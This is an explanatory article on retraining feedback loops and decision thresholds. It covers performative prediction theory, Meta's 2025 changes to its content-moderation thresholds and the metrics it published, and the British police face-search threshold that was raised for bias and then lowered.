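A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not train each model on the previous group's answers, because that would have required a series of experiments. They trained all six models on optimal solutions instead. A model trained on people's answers might repeat their mistakes, which could be harder for them to notice. When Sühr and colleagues later trained models on the participants' answers, the quality of those models varied widely. The assumption that a new model perfectly reproduces people's decisions may therefore be too optimistic, and the 92% figure is best read as a projection.

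### When repeated retraining converges

The study builds on a theory of performative prediction, which concerns predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe retraining in such cases as a sequence:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

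Here $\theta_t$ stands for the current model's parameters, and $D(\theta_t)$ for the data that result from deploying it. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $Z$. Under this formula, the next model is the one with the lowest average loss on data that the current model has shaped.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this sequence converges to a single stable model if

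$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond to the model. Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$ units.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high value means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from the best ones.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

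Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is 0.5, ten retrainings leave less than a thousandth of the original distance.

When the condition does not hold, retraining can cycle forever. In one example from the paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less. If the model predicts 1, the outcomes are 0, so the retrained model predicts 0 and the outcomes become 1. A navigation app could cause a similar cycle by sending all drivers to whichever road was empty the day before. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a failed condition removes only the guarantee of convergence, so retraining may still converge.

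Even if retraining settles on a stable model, another model may make better predictions. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% plus one-fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the true chance of heads and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% would have a lower error, 0.1833, even though the true chance would then be only about 77%. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes heads more common, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

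In that example, the stable model is only slightly worse than the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves, with another example, that the only stable model can have the highest possible error once its effect on the data is included. This happens when $\varepsilon$ is more than half of $\gamma/\beta$, which is possible even when the convergence condition holds.

### Adding labels from people who never saw the model

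In the loop that Sühr and colleagues describe, every training label comes from someone who has seen a recommendation. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when some labels come from people working without a model's recommendation. In their example, some users tag their own photos, while others let a model do it. The developer then collects tagged photos from the internet to train the next model and can't tell which tags came from people.

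1. Train the first model on examples labelled by people.
2. In each round, add $m$ new examples that people labelled without the model, and $k$ that the current model labelled without anyone checking.
3. Retrain from scratch on all the data so far, and repeat.

Taori and Hashimoto tracked a chosen measure of bias, such as the share of people the model labels as female. Let $\delta$ be the most by which this share can differ between a model's predictions and its training data. Taori and Hashimoto proved that, however many rounds there are, the bias can move away from its level in the original human data by at most

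$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

provided that $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does. If the model labels half of the new examples, the limit is $2\delta$. If it labels 80% of them, the limit is $5\delta$. With no independent labels at all, $m$ is zero and the formula gives no limit. The labels in the $m$ group are useful because the model had no part in them, so a correction from someone who has seen the model's answer may be worth less.

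A model can exaggerate a pattern in its training data even when it makes the best possible guess about each example. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the photos distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A model that labels every woman a nurse is right 67% of the time. A model that labels a random two-thirds of them nurses would keep the original proportions but be right only 56% of the time. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 labels every woman a nurse, because every photo gets a "nurse" score of 0.67. The labels it adds to the training data are therefore more biased than those the less accurate random method would add.

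In the first experiment, half of the images showed dogs, and the dataset grew from 50,000 images to 500,000 over 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share of images it classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4 points. Accuracy rose because the additional data helped more than the wrong labels hurt. The increase in bias was small, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed it.

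The second experiment used photos of people doing things such as cooking. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these activities female. After 16 rounds, this share had risen to 95% when the model labelled half of the new photos and 97% when it labelled 80%. The formula set no useful limit here, since even doubling the initial gap of 20 points would allow a share of 110%. In activities where most people were male, the model increasingly labelled people male, so an average across all activities could have hidden both changes.

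A third experiment compared two ways of generating text with a small language model that completed sentences. When the model searched for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks in a completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, more than the formula had predicted. When it chose words at random in proportion to their probability, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The experiment with hospital photos had a similar result, in that always choosing the likeliest answer exaggerated a pattern that random choice mostly preserved.

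### Weak signals and strong influence

The condition from Perdomo and colleagues limits how much a model can influence its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows mathematically that retraining can still recover useful information when that influence is much stronger. Retraining then needs a stable signal, meaning a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions most prominently. Actual watch time then depends on both the video's quality $q$ and the current prediction $f_t$. After retraining, the new prediction is

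$$f_{t+1} = \alpha q + \beta f_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the stable signal and $\beta$ now stands for the model's influence. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 10% on quality and 90% on the model's ranking. Applied to watch time, this means $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$. Say that two videos have qualities of 10 and 5 minutes, but the first model predicts 4 and 12. One retraining changes the predictions to 4.6 and 11.3. After ten, they are 7.9 and 7.4, so the better video is finally ahead, and they eventually reach 10 and 5.

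If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit. Developers can prevent this by rescaling all the predictions after each round or by penalising large predictions during training. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the update becomes

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha q + \beta f_t}{1+\lambda}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, the predictions for the two videos settle at 2 and 1 minutes. The order is right, but the numbers are far too low. A platform that promoted only videos with a predicted watch time of at least five minutes would now promote neither. Retraining can therefore recover a good ranking, but the operator still has to find a new threshold with independent labels.

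Even the ranking can be wrong if the model influences some items more than others. Suppose there is no penalty and $\beta$ is 0.5 for the better video and 0.9 for the worse one. Their predictions settle at 2 and 5 minutes, which ranks the worse video first. Human review could have the same problem if reviewers rely on the model more for some kinds of items than for others. A stable signal can also be wrong. If all reviewers share a prejudice unrelated to the model, retraining will preserve it.

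Hardt also explains how to estimate the model's influence from two retrainings. In the first example, the predictions for the better video are 4, 4.6 and 5.14 minutes. The second change, 0.54, is 90% of the first, 0.6, so $\beta$ is 0.9. The part due to quality is $4.6 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1$, and the final prediction will be $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. An operator could calculate this without waiting for the predictions to settle, but the method fails if the videos or the audience change in the meantime.

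The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on their own output. If 80% of each new training set comes from the current model and the developer discards older data, the remaining error shrinks by 20% per round. If the developer keeps all the old data, the error shrinks much more slowly, and halving it eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about 32. In the hospital simulation, by contrast, discarding old records did harm because they were the only ones the model hadn't influenced. Hardt assumes that every round includes fresh data the model hasn't influenced, and that each model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. The image models in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments did not reproduce those proportions exactly.

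### How giving feedback affects the reviewer

These theories mostly treat people's response to a model as fixed. But correcting a system can change what people think of it, which may affect how they correct it later. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to check what they presented as a system that drew boxes around faces in photos. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand to control the errors.

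In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, one group corrected a system's results on photos by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong. Over three rounds of 30 photos, the system's accuracy either rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Whether or not the system had improved, people who fixed the boxes thought it was less accurate and trusted it less than the other group. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing the mistakes made people remember them more easily.

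The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these factors in an experiment with 107 people, including some from the earlier study. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Believing that the system was learning made no measurable difference. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was statistically significant in this experiment. The effect on perceived accuracy came close. People who fixed boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed. Accuracy estimates fell in all the groups between the first and last rounds.

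Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, had the opposite result. A system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some participants could replace these with words they considered more relevant, but doing so had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. In every group, people thought the system became more accurate over time, although its accuracy again stayed at 80%. This happened even when the researchers varied the order of the passages.

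Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference arises because the position of a face is a fact, while the relevance of a word is partly a matter of opinion. They did not test this directly, and the difference could also arise because the text system explained its decisions and the face detector did not.

In these experiments, people's opinions of a system sometimes rose and sometimes fell even though the system had not changed. If reviewers check more carefully when they think a system is getting worse, they will make more corrections to the same model, and if they think it is improving, they may check less and miss more errors. A rule that adjusts the threshold according to the correction rate would then be responding to a change in how carefully reviewers check. The experiments did not measure whether people's later corrections changed, but an operator could find out by adding the same number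 of known errors to reviewers' work each month and counting how many they correct.

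## Meta's higher thresholds for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised the thresholds at which its classifiers remove posts because it believed they were removing too many harmless ones. It has since published figures on mistaken removals and on how often people see posts that break its rules. These figures cover both kinds of error, but they can't show how much of the change in errors came from the higher thresholds, because Meta changed many other things at the same time.

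### How a post comes down

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that AI models predict whether a post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence. Separate software then decides whether to delete the post, make it less prominent or send it to human reviewers. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) says that software was already making some decisions alone, in areas where posts were very likely to break the rules.

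Posts reach reviewers when software flags them or users report them. Meta moves a post up the queue if it could do serious harm, is spreading quickly or seems likely to break the rules. Reviewers record which rule a post breaks, and their decisions become labels for training the classifiers. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) calls this a "human-technology feedback loop". This is also selective review on a very large scale, because posts that neither software nor users notice get no label.

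Language models now narrow the selection further. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the models were taking posts out of the review queue when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but if a model wrongly takes out a harmful post, the post may never reach anyone who could correct the mistake.

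According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, users can appeal a removal unless there are extreme safety concerns. Meta also restores posts without an appeal when it discovers a mistake.

### What a successful appeal changes

Restoring one post may not stop the system from removing the next copy. In 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Meta had put the image in a Media Matching Service bank, which holds digital fingerprints of known images so that software can find and remove copies. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of the appeals succeeded, yet Meta left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case.

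A higher classifier threshold would not have helped, because the mistake was in the bank. The Oversight Board warned that these banks can amplify the effect of a wrong decision.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023) describes how appeals can correct a bank. Most banks had automatic alerts for sudden rises in appeals. Staff then reviewed the images, took out any that didn't belong and added harmless ones to an "ignore" bank so that software wouldn't remove them again. Some teams also had an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspended a group of matches after a few successful appeals if the ratio of successes to failures was high enough. It would presumably have stopped the removals of the cartoon long before the 215th appeal. Meta expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker but said standards would continue to differ between banks.

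The Board also asked Meta to publish the error rate of its banks for each policy. Meta declined, arguing that the figures could mislead because a later step may fix an earlier mistake. That concern is reasonable, but in the Colombian case the user's appeal did not fix the mistake. Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, and only a further review found that the post had broken no rules.

Meta has disclosed less about how overturned decisions affect its classifiers. It trains them on reviewers' decisions, but its descriptions do not give an overturn rate at which it would raise a threshold. Management appears to have decided on the 2025 increase in thresholds after an estimate of mistakes.

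### The decision to accept more misses

In December 2024 Meta acknowledged that its error rates were "too high", according to The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly* (2024). It was removing millions of posts and other items a day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded actions against large spam attacks.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the response in a January 2025 speech. Meta would require "much higher confidence" from its filters before they took down a post. The filters would focus on illegal material and severe violations, and Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and accepted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff", which is the expected effect of a higher threshold.

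Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules. The new rules allowed previously prohibited posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025).

By the end of March, Meta had taken further steps in the United States. It audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers more signals to make them more accurate. It raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

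These steps have different effects. Switching off a classifier is like setting its threshold above every score, so it makes no false positives but also misses every harmful post. Better signals can reduce both false positives and misses. An additional layer of review works more like a higher threshold. Suppose each reviewer wrongly votes to remove 20% of harmless posts and wrongly votes to keep 10% of harmful ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must agree to a removal, only 4% of the harmless posts come down, but 19% of the harmful ones stay up. Meta has not published separate results for each step.

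### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

Meta reported that its mistakes in the US fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

Much of the 50% reduction in mistakes could have come from removing fewer posts. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake. If it removes only 500 at the same error rate, it makes 75 mistakes, also half as many. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group based in Lebanon, objected that the improvement was largely a by-product of looking for fewer violations. Engadget noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the 50% figure.

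Removals did fall sharply. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) compares the first quarter of 2025 with the same quarter a year earlier:

| Reason for removal | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | 3.4 million | −54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | −35% |
| Spam | 436 million | 366 million | −16% |

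The size of the fall in spam removals depends on the baseline. Engadget reports a fall of half because it compares them with the previous quarter, when Meta removed 730 million items.

The drop in removals for hateful conduct is the hardest to interpret, because some of the posts Meta left up no longer broke its rules. Bullying falls under a separate policy, so the drop in removals for bullying is probably better evidence of weaker enforcement. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the higher thresholds, since Meta had also stopped scanning for many less severe violations.

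Appeals and restored posts also decreased, which Meta said corresponded to the drop in removals. Users have fewer decisions to appeal when Meta removes fewer posts, so the decrease alone does not show that the remaining removals were more accurate.

Precision is a better test because it measures mistakes as a share of removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of removed content as violating or not. Sometimes two people judge the same item, and a third settles disagreements. Unlike a count of successful appeals, this method includes removals that nobody contested. But the samples contain only content that Meta acted on, so they don't show what violating content it missed.

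Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta removed less than 1% of everything people produced on the two platforms, and it removed less than 0.1% by mistake. The 0.1% figure is small mainly because Meta removes so little of what people post.

By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram's precision had clearly improved since the previous autumn, while Facebook's had barely changed.

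It is harder to say how much precision improved after the thresholds rose. The December 2024 estimate of one or two mistakes in ten implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so the gain on Facebook by late 2025 could have been anywhere from almost nothing to ten points. The two measures also cover different removals. The 2024 estimate excluded spam attacks, while Meta says only that the later figure covers the majority of its enforcement actions. Facebook's higher European figure, 0.96, was for automated moderation only.

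A single figure for a whole platform can also hide large differences between types of content. Suppose a platform removes 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and 5 million supposed threats with 60% precision. Its overall precision is 94%, even though two in five of the posts removed as threats were harmless. Meta recognises this problem when it estimates false positives. It calculates the number for each type of violation separately and then adds them up, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). The same page confirms that the total depends on how much Meta removes, even when precision stays the same.

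False positives rose again in the fourth quarter of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled their number during "a very brief period", but the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady. Meta's summary gives neither the number nor the length of the period. If false positives had doubled for three days in a 92-day quarter, the quarterly total would have risen by only about 3%. A quarterly average can therefore hide a serious failure, which is a good reason to monitor mistakes daily.

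### Prevalence as a check on missed harm

Meta finds out what its systems miss by estimating prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. A prevalence of 0.07% means seven such views in every 10,000. Reviewers label samples of what people see, so the estimate works like a random audit.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
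|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | One or two in ten | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | Down by half in the US | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Down by over 75% in the US | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | About one in ten worldwide | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures |
| Late 2025 | Steady, apart from the bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
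| Spring 2026 | About one in eleven worldwide | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In summer 2025 Meta changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which it said affected how they labelled the samples. Because the reviewers' standard drifted, the prevalence figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The last figure is about three times the first, but people did not necessarily see three times as much violent content. Meta also planned to start using AI tools to measure prevalence and to include the results in its next reports, so the 2026 figures may not be fully comparable with those for 2025 either.

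The rise in violent content on Facebook in the first half of 2025 is more informative. Meta said its work on reducing mistakes was partly responsible for the first increase and was the cause of the second. It then took steps to limit the increase, including better guidance on enforcement. So by Meta's own account, fewer wrongful removals came with more violent content. The drop in late 2025, which Meta credited to its automatic detection, also suggests that enforcement can noticeably affect what people see.

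The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose less, from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and Meta blamed a surge in March. It rose again in the summer, but Meta attributed that mostly to the changes in labelling.

SMEX raised a more basic objection, that Meta measured prevalence in 2025 under looser rules than before. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views are of hateful posts, and new rules permit the posts in four of those views. Prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.06%, although people see the same posts. If views of the posts that are still banned then rise by two-thirds, prevalence returns to 0.10% and appears unchanged. The objection is strongest for hateful conduct, where Meta is known to have loosened the rules. It is weaker for violent content, where the reported figures rose anyway. Meta could answer it by labelling the same sample of posts under both the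 old and new rules.

Prevalence is also an average across everyone, so it can miss harm to a small group. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group assessed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress and found that abuse had tripled since Meta's changes. Such abuse could triple with little change in overall prevalence, because these comments are a tiny fraction of what people see on Facebook. But comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of Meta's changes from that of political events, including a change of president in the same month.

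### Waiting for a report

Meta also publishes a proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that Meta found before anyone reported it. In 2023 this rate was above 90% for most types of violation, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023). Social Media Today reported that the rate for bullying and harassment dropped by 20% over the first three quarters of 2025. Meta had intended to rely more on reports, so a drop was expected.

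The proactive rate is easy to mistake for recall. Suppose a platform has 1,000 harmful posts and removes 100 of them, 97 before anyone reports them. Its proactive rate is 97% and its recall is 10%. A drop in the proactive rate can show that a company relies more on user reports than it did before, but harmful posts that neither users nor classifiers notice don't affect the rate.

The same caution applies to the most severe content, which Meta still looks for automatically. In the first half of 2026, it acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). These figures are good evidence that Meta did not switch to waiting for reports in this area, but they don't measure how much it missed.

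SMEX argued that user reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because they depend on individual judgment and people use the reporting tools inconsistently. Facebook itself said in 2020 that AI often detected violations more accurately than users did. Zuckerberg replied that the filters took down a lot of content they shouldn't have. Both could be right about different material, since software may be better at recognising copies of a banned image, while the target of an insult may understand it better than any classifier. But hateful posts in a group whose members agree with them may attract no reports.

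*Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Meta agreed in November 2026 to let people in the European Union report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks. The agreement settled a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, without a fine. Easier reporting may bring more illegal posts to Meta's attention, but it helps less with posts that break only Meta's own rules.

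### Which mistakes matter more

Meta's strongest argument for higher thresholds is that wrongful removals harm people who have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, partly agreed. In January 2025 it welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. A higher threshold might therefore protect some of the people whom looser rules exposed to more abuse. EFF hoped Meta would apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, not only to disputed topics in US politics.

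Meta's removals fell sharply in early 2025 but did not come close to stopping. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. That warning was about what the new policy allowed, and Meta continued to act on reports.

The Oversight Board was more concerned with how Meta had made the decision. In April 2025, the Board said in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not made public what checks, if any, it had done on their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether reducing automated detection could have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries with armed conflicts or other recent crises.

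That question cannot be answered from Meta's worldwide averages, because incitement could rise sharply in a country in conflict without visibly changing global prevalence. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) partly addresses the problem. It describes newer AI systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Broader coverage should help in countries where the old classifiers worked badly or not at all, but Meta would need to publish results by language or country to show that it has helped.

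Meta could measure the effect of the thresholds more directly by taking a random sample of posts and recording which ones the old thresholds would have removed but the new ones would not. Reviewers would label those posts without knowing their scores, once under the old rules and once under the new. The results would show how many harmless and how many harmful posts the higher thresholds had left up. Meta already labels random samples to measure prevalence, so it would mainly need to keep the scores and the old settings as well.

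### Better classifiers and automated appeals

A better classifier can miss fewer violations and also remove fewer harmless posts. In early tests, Meta found that AI systems for detecting sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta plans to rely mainly on such systems only where they consistently outperform its existing ones, and it compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to language models. Overall precision held up over the same period, but Meta would have to publish precision for nudity alone to show that the models had not lowered prevalence by removing more harmless posts as well.

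Automation can also weaken appeals as a source of corrections. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. In March, Meta had said that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both statements can be true if many users give up, or are rejected by software, before their appeal reaches a person.

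If similar models make the original decision and judge the appeal, they may well make the same mistakes. A low rate of successful appeals would then show mainly that the models agree with each other. Meta's precision samples could still reveal wrongly removed posts if people keep labeling the samples independently. But Meta defines precision as a measure of content, so it may not capture wrongly deleted accounts.

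## A police face-search threshold raised and then lowered

Meta raised its thresholds to reduce wrongful removals. British police also raised the threshold of their national face-search system, in September 2024, because it wrongly matched some groups much more often than others. They lowered it again the following month after officers complained that they were getting too few leads. Most of the people the system wrongly listed as possible suspects didn't know they had been listed, so they had no reason to complain.

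### How a search works

The Police National Database combines records from forces across the UK, including about 19 million custody images, which are photos of people taken when police detained them. Police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. The government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system describes the process:

1. An investigator has a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media.
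2. The software compares it with the custody images and gives each one a score for similarity.
3. The software returns a list of candidates, up to a maximum number. If police have set a threshold, the list includes only images that score above it.
4. A trained operator compares the candidates' faces with the probe image.
5. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again and looks for other evidence. Police treat the match as a lead, not as proof.

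A search is a miss if the database holds an image of the person in the probe image but the candidate list omits that person. If the database has no image of the person, a search that returns any candidates is a false positive. Police usually can't tell in advance whether the person is in the database.

### Raised in September, lowered in October

Wilding and Boffey made the threshold change public in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based partly on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces objected, and the NPCC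 reversed the change the next month.

According to the documents, the higher threshold reduced bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Police forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said trained officers carefully review results before any further action. It had also bought a replacement algorithm.

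Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, replied that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches also divert police resources, which makes policing less effective. In a statement from their association, the APCC (2025), police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, criticised the safeguards. They knew of no individual who had come to harm, but thought this was "more by luck than design". In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

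The forces' objection deserves to be taken seriously, because a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many correct matches they lost. Two invented sets of results for 1,000 searches produce exactly the same fall:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **If most lost lists were wrong** | | |
| Lists that include the right person | 150 | 140 |
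| Lists with only wrong people | 410 | 0 |
| **If most lost lists were right** | | |
| Lists that include the right person | 450 | 140 |
| Lists with only wrong people | 110 | 0 |

With the higher threshold, police lose 10 correct leads and avoid 410 useless lists if most of the lost lists were wrong, but they lose 310 correct leads if most were right. Officers who noticed only that lists had become rarer couldn't have known which was the case.

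Figures from Scotland suggest that correct lists may be fairly uncommon. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 Police Scotland searches, about 2%. Of the two databases searched, the Police National Database produced 57 of the 81. But according to Computer Weekly, Police Scotland holds almost no data on its use of the technology, so the true number could be higher.

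### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, came out in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, along with some police cadets. They took custody-style photos, phone pictures and ordinary camera pictures, and the volunteers also took selfies.

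The researchers searched for these faces among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photos. They chose roughly equal numbers of images of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database included another picture of the volunteer. In 3,914 it did not, so any candidate the search returned was a false positive.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates when the right person isn't in the database. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of searches that found a volunteer who was in the database.

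| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was also higher for people under 42 than for older people. At 0.85, the differences were not statistically significant.

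Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This matches the results at a threshold of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, though the exact ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women is based on very few errors. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%. The ratio fell to about five to one, but the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the bias look smaller as a ratio, even though it raises the false positive rate far more for Black women than for white women.

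Raising the threshold creates a different disparity. At 0.90, nobody got a false match, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. These missed matches matter if police are searching for a missing person or trying to identify someone who has died, which the government also lists as uses of the system.

### Who ends up on the list

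A false match directly affects the person wrongly listed, not the unknown person in the probe image, though the two are usually of the same ethnicity and gender. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly listed if probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales.

Black women made up about 1% of the arrests in that calculation. At a threshold of 0.70, they made up 9% of the top-ranked candidates in searches for people outside the database. White men made up 69% of the arrests but only 29% of those candidates.

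With no threshold, only 4% of the top candidates were Black women, but every search returned someone, whereas only 13% of searches did at 0.70. The number of Black women wrongly ranked first falls from about 40 per 1,000 searches with no threshold to about 12 at 0.70. A threshold can therefore increase a group's share of the errors while reducing the number of people in that group who are wrongly listed. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who gets listed more than the software's bias does.

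These rates may not apply to real searches. The volunteers' photos were generally sharp and well posed, while CCTV images may be blurred or taken from a bad angle. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so many more people in it might resemble the person in a probe image. If each face had the same independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.04% would rise to about 4%. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores, and that police may need to adjust the threshold for different kinds of search.

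### The threshold police use

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, and the laboratory's report doesn't identify it. The government's *Summary* offers a clue by reporting that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database.

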